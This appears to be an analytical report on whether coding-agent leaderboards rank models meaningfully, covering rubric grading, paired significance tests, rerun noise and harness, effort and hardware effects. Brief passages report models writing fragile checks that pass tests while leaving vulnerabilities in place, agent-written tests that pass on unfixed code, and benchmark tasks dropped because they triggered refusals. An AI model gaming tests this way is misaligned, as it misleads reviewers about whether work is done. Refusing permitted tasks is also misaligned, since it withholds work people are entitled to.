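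Version 2.0 of FrontierCode has 43% more blocking criteria and puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. It requires an agent to infer a lot from a short request. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a neighbouring function, the agent should find and fix both.

Claude Opus 5.5 currently leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, Grok 4.7 at 28.6%, Gemini 4 Argon at 26.3%, Muse Wonder 1.0 at 24.3%, SWE-2 at 23.9%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 19.3% and Kimi K3 at 17.7%. On version 1.1, the same eight models scored within 11 points of each other.

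It is hard to say what 45.5% means for a real project, partly because Lu and colleagues report no score for human contributors comparable to METR's 68%. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, and Cognition says its audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged code. Some changes that projects accepted might therefore fail the rubric, which records a maintainer's considered opinion after days of work on one task and is probably stricter than an ordinary review.

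Ordinary reviews can be lax. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Nine brought no significant speedup or made the software slower, and in 17 of 28 cases the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. FrontierCode's check on the agent's own tests would have caught those 17. A maintainer's approval is therefore an imperfect standard too, though it covers things that hidden tests leave out.

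Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells Devin, and it trains SWE-2 and ranks it on its own board. It is an Anthropic customer too. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research and a co-author of FrontierCode, calls Claude Fable 5 the first model he would leave running overnight. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which protects them from memorisation but stops outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro. Its claim of accuracy rests on its own analysis, and Lu and colleagues describe the result in one place as 81% fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as 81% fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. Still, SWE-2 fell in the ranking under version 2.0, which would be unlikely if Cognition had rigged the board.

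### Does grading for quality change the order?

A table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives seven models' scores on FrontierCode 1.1 and on two leaderboards that grade only by tests, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% (1st) | 57.9% (1st) | 74.1% (1st) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% (2nd) | 55.8% (2nd) | 67.4% (6th) |
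| SWE-2 | 50.0% (3rd) | 27.3% (4th) | 73.0% (2nd) |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.0% (4th) | 20.3% (6th) | 67.5% (5th) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% (5th) | 37.3% (3rd) | 72.7% (3rd) |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% (6th) | 21.5% (5th) | 68.5% (4th) |
| SWE-1.7 | 42.0% (7th) | 7.6% (7th) | 37.7% (7th) |

The boards agree on first and last place and disagree in between. Fable 5.1 ranks second on FrontierCode and sixth on DeepSWE, but this isn't clear evidence that tests undervalue good code, because the model also ranks second on Terminal-Bench, which doesn't grade quality. The rankings on the two test-only boards, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, are less similar (correlation 0.61) than those on Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode (0.82).

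Those correlations are only rough because they cover seven models, with several gaps of a point or less. They show that a different order on FrontierCode can't simply be attributed to its stricter grading, since the boards also use different tasks. METR avoided this problem by comparing test results with maintainers' judgments of the same patches.

### Evidence on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's review with models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the trend in METR's data doesn't help predict what a repeat would find. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

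FrontierCode offers some indirect evidence of improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on its 100 hardest tasks in June 2026, at 34.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached 54.6%. Cognition revised the benchmark from version 1.0 to 1.1 between the two results, so better code may not explain the whole rise.

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two 2026 models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six serious vulnerabilities. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and changed nothing else in the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests but left the underlying flaw in place. Routine bug fixes would probably go better, because these were hard cases and the prompts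 varied in how complete and correct their information was.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The test was not a code review, however, and no one has measured what share of a late-2026 model's passing patches a maintainer would merge.

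## Whether a gap between two scores is real

Even if a leaderboard graded every solution correctly and a maintainer would merge every solution that passed, one system could score two points higher than another by luck. The benchmark's tasks may happen to suit the higher-scoring system. Its recorded run may also have gone unusually well, because a coding agent sometimes passes a task on one attempt and fails it on another. A team can rely on a gap only if it is larger than luck usually produces.

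### The margin around one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. A buyer cares about the pass rate on the whole pool, and the score is only an estimate of it. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

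The two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified each pass 396 of the 500 tasks, so *p* is 0.792. The standard error is √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500), which is 0.018, or 1.8 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, about 3.6 points, so each entry's pass rate on the whole pool plausibly lies between 75.6% and 82.8%.

The margin of error on the difference between two scores is larger than the margin on either score, because both scores are uncertain. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For two scores near 79%, this standard error is 2.6 points, so the margin is about 5.0 points.

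This is still smaller than the 7.1-point gap at which the two entries' ranges would stop overlapping, so entries with overlapping ranges aren't necessarily tied. Scale's rule for ranks on SWE-Bench Pro, which requires that ranges not overlap, is therefore stricter than a test of the difference between scores. Its tie for first place includes Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Spark, although Muse Spark 1.1 scores 6.5 points higher. If Scale's printed margins are 95% margins, the margin on that difference is at most 5.1 points, so the gap is probably real.

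The formula assumes that the builders drew each task independently. SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from only 12 projects, and a system that handles one project badly may fail many of its tasks. When Miller allowed for groups of related questions, the standard error tripled on one reading test and grew by only a tenth on another. The 3.6-point margin may therefore be too small. It also accounts only for luck in choosing among similar tasks, so it doesn't show how a system would do on a different kind of work.

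### Comparing two systems task by task

Adding the two standard errors in this way ignores that both systems attempted the same 500 tasks. Some tasks are easy for every system and others are hard for all of them. This variation affects both scores equally, so it should not count as uncertainty about which system is better. A paired test removes it by comparing the two results on each task. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two systems' variances minus twice their covariance, so the more often the systems pass and fail the same tasks, the smaller the margin of error.

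Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the paired and unpaired formulas on 40 pairs of models from a leaderboard of question-answering tests. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions to detect the same gap.

The standard paired test for pass/fail results is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It uses only the discordant tasks, those that one system passes and the other fails. If the two systems were equally good, each discordant task would be equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%.

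The results for the two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified are:

| | Second entry passes | Second entry fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First entry passes** | 378 tasks | 18 tasks |
| **First entry fails** | 18 tasks | 86 tasks |

The two entries' results differ on only 36 tasks. Each entry solved 18 that the other did not, so the p-value is 1. For a significant difference with 36 such tasks, one entry would have to solve at least 25 of them and the other at most 11, a lead of 14 tasks, or 2.8 points. The unpaired calculation required a lead of about 5.0 points.

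Either of the tied entries could still be a couple of points better on the wider pool of tasks, because the paired margin of error on their difference is about 2.4 points. A paired test needs each entry's result on every task, which SWE-bench publishes but many other leaderboards don't.

### Ranks at the top of SWE-bench Verified

In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this test to the public SWE-bench results as of July 30, 2026. They compared each of the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified with the one below it, and none of the 29 pairs differed significantly (the smallest p-value was 0.545). The median gap between neighbours was one task, while the median number of tasks that only one of the two solved was 61. With 61 such tasks, a lead would have to be about 17 tasks to be significant, and the first and thirtieth entries are only 44 tasks apart.

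Entries further apart do differ. Of the 435 possible pairs in the top 30, 194 differed significantly at the 5% level. About 20 pairs could pass that test by chance even if all the entries were equally good, and 41 remained significant after a standard correction for this. Liu and colleagues also sorted the entries into tiers, each containing a leading entry and those the test could not distinguish from it. This gave three tiers of 8, 12 and 10 entries, or two tiers of 19 and 11 after the correction. These results give a team some support for choosing an entry from the top tier over one from the bottom tier, but none for choosing third place over fourth.

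The same method finds plenty of differences where they exist. The original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks, separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs:

| SWE-bench set | Tasks | Entries compared | Points between best and worst | Neighbouring pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 30 | 8.8 | 0 of 29 |
| Lite | 299 | 30 | 21.1 | 0 of 29 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 18.3 | 0 of 11 |
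| Test (the original) | 2,294 | 24 | 52.4 | 14 of 23 |

The larger number of tasks is only part of the explanation, because scores on the original set are also more spread out. Its 24 entries range from 0.2% to 52.6%, and the median gap between neighbours is 42 tasks, or 1.8 points, compared with 0.2 points on Verified. Even with 2,294 tasks, it would be hard to rank systems as close together as the leaders on Verified.

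One system's lead over another is significant when it exceeds roughly 1.96 times the square root of the number of discordant tasks, which are those that only one of the two systems solves. Suppose two systems disagree on 54 of 500 tasks and split them 28 to 26. The lead is 2 tasks, but it would have to be more than 14 to be significant. If the benchmark grew and the systems kept disagreeing at the same rate and with the same split, the lead would grow in proportion to the number of tasks, while the threshold would grow only with its square root. The lead would become significant when the benchmark was 52 times larger, at about 26,000 tasks. Liu and colleagues found the same median requirement for neighbouring systems at the top of the leaderboard that were not exactly tied. The lead would still be only 0.4 percentage points, which few teams would have reason to care about.

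Most of the existing tasks do not help to compare the leaders. All of the top ten entries pass 285 of the 500 tasks and none passes another 51, so only 164 tasks distinguish any of them from the others. Removing the uninformative tasks can widen the gaps between scores without giving any better evidence about the order. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 on the 209 tasks that distinguished the top 20, the spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. McNemar's test still found no significant difference between any neighbouring pair, because it had never used the discarded tasks.

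According to *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong et al., 2026), the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three distinct tiers in September 2024. The top ten now span 3.6 points and form one tier, although together they still fail 9% of the tasks. The single tier is a borderline result, because the top ten split into two tiers in 59% of random resamples of the tasks. Lenient grading also hides some differences. After stricter tests corrected the verdicts, the top tier among the 30 best entries shrank from 23 agents to five.

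### A second analysis of the same board

In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) examined all 45 pairs in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified. Huang called a pair "stable" only if the 95% interval on its difference excluded zero, the gap was at least two points, and giving each of the 12 projects equal weight didn't change the conclusion. Five pairs were stable, one depended on the mix of tasks, and 39 were unresolved.

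Even the gaps in the five stable pairs could be due to luck. Each interval is valid for a pair chosen in advance, but a reader who scans 45 pairs for a winner has 45 chances to be misled. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for this, none of the 45 excluded zero.

Huang's paper and the one by Liu and colleagues use matching snapshots of the leaderboard, though Huang accessed the results on June 2, eight weeks earlier. Both snapshots contain 134 submissions and show two entries tied for first at 79.2%. Huang's running example compares a 79.2% entry with the one just behind the tied pair, at 78.8%. The papers' counts still can't be added together, because one covers neighbouring entries under the official score and the other covers all pairs under a reweighted score.

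All of these entries date from 2023 to 2025, so they are little help in comparing the models that teams are choosing between now. Tests of newer systems have given similar results, though. *SWE-Duel* (2026) reports a head-to-head tournament among 11 combinations of model and harness, in which no two adjacent entries in the ranking were distinguishable at the 95% level. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness finished first, but its plausible ranks ranged from first to fifth.

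*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares models' scores on several published coding benchmarks and finds no significant difference on any of them between models with adjacent ranks, or between any two of the top five. It had to use an unpaired test because the benchmarks' papers give only total scores, and a paired test might have found some differences. On the 280 items of the paper's own benchmark, three of the nine pairs of adjacent models differed significantly.

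### Whether tied systems are good at different things

If two systems tie, a team might hope to use each one for the tasks it does better. Liu and colleagues tested for such complementary strengths with a measure they call nesting, the share of tasks passed by the weaker system that the stronger one also passes. Nesting is 1 if the stronger system passes every task the weaker one does.

Among the 16 entries that passed at least 370 tasks, the median nesting (the share of the weaker system's successes that the stronger system also passed) was 0.935. If each system's passes were scattered at random, this share would equal the stronger system's overall pass rate, which had a median of 0.774. The leaders' successes therefore overlap far more than chance would produce at their pass rates, mainly on the tasks that are easy for all of them.

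The practical gain from combining systems is correspondingly small. Between them, the top two entries pass 414 tasks, only 18 more than either does alone, and all ten leaders together pass 449. Achieving even these gains requires knowing which system's patch is correct for each task, which the benchmark determines with hidden tests.

This is evidence against these entries having complementary strengths, but it comes from one benchmark of mostly small Python fixes. Each entry also has only one recorded run, so luck may account for some of the 36 tasks that separate the top two.

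### Running the same tasks again

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, running each configuration ten times for a total of 60,000 trajectories. (Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its next word.) The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation, the typical distance of one run from the average, was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Qwen3-32B in one harness averaged 23.9%, but its runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a maker that published only its best run would report a score 2.5 points above the average.

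Even at temperature zero, which should make a model repeat itself exactly, its output can vary between runs because rounding errors and the way servers group requests change the calculation slightly. A small early difference can alter everything after it. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django task at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens of reasoning. One then searched a single file, put its new method in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, examined the code more closely and passed.

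Devstral 2, the strongest model in the study, averaged 63.5% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, or 5.5 tasks. If luck on one task is independent of luck on the others, two runs would differ on about 60 tasks on average (twice the square of 5.5). Neighbouring systems in the top 30 have different results on a median of 61 tasks. The match may be partly coincidence, because Devstral 2 is weaker than those systems and ten runs give only a rough standard deviation. Still, a good part of the apparent difference between neighbours could be variation between runs.

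Scores vary even more on a single task, because there are no other tasks to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 identical runs for each of six combinations of agent and model. The typical variation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. When two combinations were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

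### Drawing different tasks

Rerunning a benchmark shows how much scores vary between runs, but not how they would change with other tasks. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that variation between tasks wouldn't matter if people cared only about the tasks in the test, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public. A team that will use a model on its own code cares about the model's underlying ability, so it has to allow for both variation between runs and the choice of tasks.

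Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, measured separately how much current models' scores vary with the choice of tasks and how much they vary when the same tasks are rerun. Their benchmark has 100 tasks that engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote for projects they knew, and its graders give partial credit. Seven models attempted each task five times. The margins of error were 3.3 to 5.5 points for the choice of tasks and 0.4 to 1.9 points for reruns. They conclude that most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the benchmark.

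Vrdoljak and colleagues' rerun margins look much smaller than the 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues reported, mostly because the two figures measure different things. Bjarnason and colleagues give the distance between the best and worst of ten single runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues give a margin on the average of five runs, and averaging five runs divides the noise by the square root of five, about 2.2. Undoing the averaging gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 2.2 points for a single run, close to the 0.7 to 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. The noise is similar even though the benchmark has a fifth as many tasks, which would normally make it noisier. This is probably because it gives partial credit, since a run that earns 0.6 instead of 0.7 on a task moves the total much less than one that fails instead of passing.

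Wang found that when two models attempt the same tasks, rerun noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of tasks. This doesn't contradict the margins of up to 5.5 points, which apply to one model's score, because part of that uncertainty disappears in a paired comparison. Averaging repeated runs then reduces the rerun noise.

The top two models on ExpertCrowd-SWE show both effects. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, and the paired 95% interval on the 3.6-point difference runs from −1.4 to 9.7, a half-width of about 5.5 points. With five runs per task, the two models' rerun margins combine to 2.4 points, while the choice of tasks contributes a margin of about 5.0. With one run per task, the rerun margin would have been about 5.4, roughly the same as the margin from the choice of tasks. Beyond five runs, only adding tasks would narrow the interval much.

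Leaderboards that run every task several times can report margins of error that are too narrow. The margins on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE show how much a score would vary if the same tasks were rerun, but not how much it would vary on other tasks.

### Stable scores from inconsistent agents

Five attempts at every task also show how reliably each model succeeds. Vrdoljak and colleagues recalculated the scores as if only a model's best attempt at each task counted:

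| Model | Average score | Best-of-five score | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 80.9% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 71.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 66.7% | 25 | 1 |

Opus 5.5 and Astra have statistically tied average scores, but they suit different uses. Opus 5.5 gets more tasks completely right at least once, so it would suit a team that can run several attempts and check them all. Astra gets more tasks right every time, which matters more to a team that runs an agent once and relies on the result. The best-of-five scores are an upper limit on what the first team would gain, because the benchmark's grader picks the best attempt, whereas the team would have to identify it themselves.

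Fable 5.1 gains the most from extra attempts, 20.2 points, because its attempts at a given task vary the most. Yet its overall score has the smallest rerun margin of the seven models, 0.4 points, because its good and bad attempts cancel out over 100 tasks. A stable benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a model will perform consistently on any one task.

The two leaders also differ in which tasks they do well on, unlike the older entries on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation between their task scores is only 0.42. They differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus 5.5 scoring higher on eight of them and Astra on six. Each task score averages five attempts, so luck in a single run can't easily explain gaps that large. Successes may be less nested here than in Liu and colleagues' results because engineers selected these tasks to be hard for current models, so few are easy for everyone,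 and because partial credit reveals differences that pass/fail grading hides.

### A gap that survives the worst case

Large gaps can be convincing even on a small benchmark. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks from the data company Surge AI. Staff-level engineers wrote the tasks to test judgment as well as working code. A model grades each attempt against a hidden list of criteria, and the attempt passes only if it meets every criterion of the two highest severities. On the board of November 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads 19 models with 52.2%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, is fifth with 32.2%, which is 20 points lower.

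Each model attempted 60 tasks three times each, but the 180 results aren't independent because attempts at the same task share its difficulty. The board doesn't publish results by task, so Heiner and colleagues calculated the margin of error under two extreme assumptions. If all the tasks were equally hard for a model, the attempts would count as 180 independent results. If a model always passed or always failed a given task, they would count as only 60. The true margin is somewhere between the two. Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 differ by 20.0 points, which is more than the margin under either the first assumption (10.0 points) or the second (17.3 points).

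Most gaps near the top of the board are too small to show a real difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is 1.6 points behind Fable 5.2, and Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.1 points behind it, but the margin for the 6.1-point gap is 10.3 points even in the favourable case. Of the board's 171 pairs of models, 78 have gaps that exceed the unfavourable margin. The same formulas apply to Terminal-Bench 4, which has 66 tasks and five attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 there by 2.1 points, which is less than even the favourable margin of 7.6 points.

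The comparison between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is also fairer than most because both models ran in Anthropic's own harness at the same reasoning setting. A team deciding whether to upgrade from Fable 5.1 has chosen its pair in advance, so it doesn't need the correction for scanning a whole table. A paired test would probably give an even narrower margin of error, since the two models attempted the same tasks.

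The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The task authors built each task around a place where a frontier model had failed. If Fable 5.1 or a closely related model was one of those models, the tasks would count against the older model more than the newer one, and the gap would overstate the improvement on work not selected this way. Surge AI's engineers tried to limit this by having several agents attempt each task, to check that it wasn't hard for only one of them.

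## How much of a score belongs to the model

Most pairs of leaderboard rows differ in more than the model, unlike Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on the sudo L7 board. Each row gives the score of a whole configuration, which includes the model, its harness, its thinking setting, the time limit and the size of the machine. The third premise, that the score belongs to the model, is safe only if the rest of the configuration matters little or affects every model alike.

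### One model in nine harnesses

Liu and colleagues identified the model and harness behind the SWE-bench Verified entries, then compared entries that used the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine harnesses, a range of 29.8 percentage points. By comparison, the top thirty entries on the leaderboard span 8.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 ranged over 19.8 points in eight harnesses, and GPT-4o over 15.6 points in six.

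When model and harness interact, the benefit of a harness depends on the model inside it. A buyer then can't correct for the harness by subtracting the same number of points from every model's score. Suppose model A scores 60% in harness X and 52% in harness Y, while model B scores 50% in X and 58% in Y. Moving from X to Y lowers A's score by eight points and raises B's by eight, so no single adjustment for Y suits both. A leads by ten points in X and trails by six in Y, so the ranking of the two models depends on the harness.

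In the public entries, an agent's effect on the score depends on the model it runs. An agent called epam-ai-run passed 95 more tasks than SWE-agent did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. Anyone who measured its advantage on the older model and subtracted it from a Sonnet 4 entry would take away 44 tasks too many, or 8.8 points, which is the gap between first and thirtieth place. The order of epam-ai-run and another agent, Agentless, even reverses between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues tested nine interactions between agent and model, and six were significant after a correction for multiple tests.

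These are records of what teams chose to submit, though, not an experiment. Each team picks both the harness and the model and decides how long to spend tuning them together. Three entries that pair epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, submitted at different dates, passed 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so results under one harness name can differ by 23 percentage points even with the same model. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) argues that a study can credit a difference to the model or the harness only if it identifies both, and 54% of the SWE-bench Verified entries have no single usable label for the model. The models are also old, from 2025 at the latest.

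### Experiments that change only the harness

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven newer models in three widely used harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. They also reran unchanged configurations to measure variation due to chance. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as an unchanged rerun. Switching the model changed 26%.

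No harness was best overall. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 mostly easier tasks, which gave 12 comparisons of two harnesses running the same model. In eight of the 12, the data were good enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent on the tasks it completed in all three, although a harness can add little when the model already passes nearly every task.

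The largest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that scored 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent, but only 70.1% in OpenCode. The cause was how the harnesses handle long replies. Every harness limits the length of a single reply, and when a reply hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, while OpenCode does not. This ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. A model that writes shorter replies would not have this problem. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode came first on the 45 hardest tasks, passing 27 in each of two runs against 21 and 20 for mini-SWE-agent, but the two harnesses were less than two points apart on the larger set.

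*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common belief that a model works best in its own maker's harness. The 80 tasks came from three private codebases and from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, which reduces the risk of memorisation. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a harness that works with any maker's models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the margins of error are wide enough that a real gap of several points is possible.

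The Opus average also combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points on the 61 repository tasks and led by 23.7 on the 19 contest tasks. Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the data, so the pattern needs testing on new data, but it suggests that a harness can suit some kinds of work and not others.

Harness design matters more when a model has little context, the text it can take in at once. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context and compared two settings of one harness. The first supplied the full conversation. The second shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The model completely solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first setting and 72 with the second. Frontier models now accept many times more text, so the result applies mainly to small models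 and very long jobs.

Public boards still show much wider spreads than these experiments do. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine Terminal-Bench entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6. The best, in a harness called ForgeCode, scores 79.8%, and the worst, in Anthropic's own Claude Code, scores 58.0%. Most of the entrants are professional harness developers with a strong incentive to tune for the test, whereas Liu and Han used the software as shipped. Scores can also depend heavily on how well a harness is connected to the benchmark. In one study that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. A 20-point spread on a board therefore probably comes partly from harness design, partly from tuning and partly from the connection to the benchmark, and a buyer is certain to get only the harness design.

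### Reasoning effort and time limits

Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they think before they act. Gorinova and colleagues point out that changing it can change output quality while the model's name and the agent's code stay the same. Leaderboards don't always make these settings easy to compare. On Scale's SWE-Bench Pro board, one row is labeled "xHigh", another "High", and others "thinking", while many list no setting.

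The effect of the thinking setting may also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off thinking in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the 45 hardest tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses. But 11 points is only five tasks, and reruns alone can change the results of a few.

More thinking takes more time, so higher effort also makes a model more likely to reach the time limit. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic explains that it replaced the Terminus-2 harness for Terminal-Bench 2.1 because, at the "xhigh" effort setting, Terminus-2 ran out of time 2.7 times as often as mini-SWE-agent. The difference came from how Terminus-2 waits for commands to finish, but the timeouts would have counted against the model.

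In Arjmandi's experiment, the rule for scoring timeouts determined which harness scored higher with Opus 4.8. Each attempt had 20 minutes, after which the system stopped the agent and graded whatever code it had written. Of the 81 attempts that ran out of time, 22 passed. Opus 4.8 hit the limit 32 times in deepagents and once in Anthropic's harness, and 11 of those 32 attempts passed. Arjmandi originally planned to count every timeout as a failure. That rule would have lowered the deepagents score from 50.0% to about 43%, and Anthropic's harness would have led by more than five points instead of trailing by one.

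Engineers have less reason to worry about which effort setting each row used when a lead is large enough to hold across settings. According to Anthropic, for example, Fable 5 at medium effort beat every other model the company tested on FrontierCode at any effort.

### The machine

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported the effect of changing only the computer on which a benchmark runs. Anthropic had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official board, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure faults. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as a hard limit and killed any task environment that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the official board used a more lenient system.

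Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from the strict ceiling to no ceiling at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The score rose by 6 points from one end to the other. The rise had two different causes:

- Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra room mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely moved, because most of the attempts that crashed were going to fail anyway.
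- Beyond that, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. The agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

Memory limits can change a ranking because models start tasks differently. One Terminal-Bench task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models begin by installing Python's standard data science packages, which exhausts a strict memory limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected. Strict limits therefore favour models whose approach needs little memory, while generous limits favour those that can use heavy tools.

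The effect is smaller on lighter work. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Much of the effect also cancels out if a board runs every entry on the same machines. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for its different models but varied in size, though it doesn't say by how much. Scores are most likely to mislead when a reader compares results from different testers. Anthropic advises doubting any lead under 3 points, on top of the ordinary statistical margin, until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. In a small example from its system card, two testers ran GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the same harness at the same effort and got 81% and 83%.

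For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then choosing reasonable settings that didn't affect the final score. Frontier models rarely or never reach the new eight-hour limit. The maintainers also removed eight tasks. Two had become too easy to show differences between the latest models, two triggered refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. The maintainers also repaired instructions, environments and graders.

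These changes reduced errors but did not remove every effect of the settings. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time even with eight hours, and it often had trouble staying within its output length limit. The maintainers had not enabled a higher output limit that might have helped.

### Makers' scores and standardised runs

A company reporting its own score chooses the harness, effort and time limit that suit its model, while an outside tester usually uses one set-up for every model. These differences add up, and on SWE-Bench Pro the two scores for the same model can be more than 25 points apart.

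The table compares model makers' own scores with results from two outside tests. One is Scale's public leaderboard. The other is *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, for which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran every model in Terminus-2, a harness whose only tool is a command line. OpenAI's scores for the two GPT-5.2 models come from AI Stats, a site that collects published scores. Google's score for Gemini is quoted from Anthropic's system card.

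| Model | Maker's score | Scale's board | CAIS, one harness for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 59.1% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.4% | 41.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.6% | 29.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 46.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 51.9% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 45.9% | 51.4% |

GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by four points in the makers' scores but trails it by 16 on Scale's board. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the first column and 7.2 in the second, but trails it by 6.2 in the third, which is from CAIS. A team choosing between those two models would get a different answer from the CAIS scores than from either of the other columns. All three gaps are larger than most gaps between models at the top of a leaderboard.

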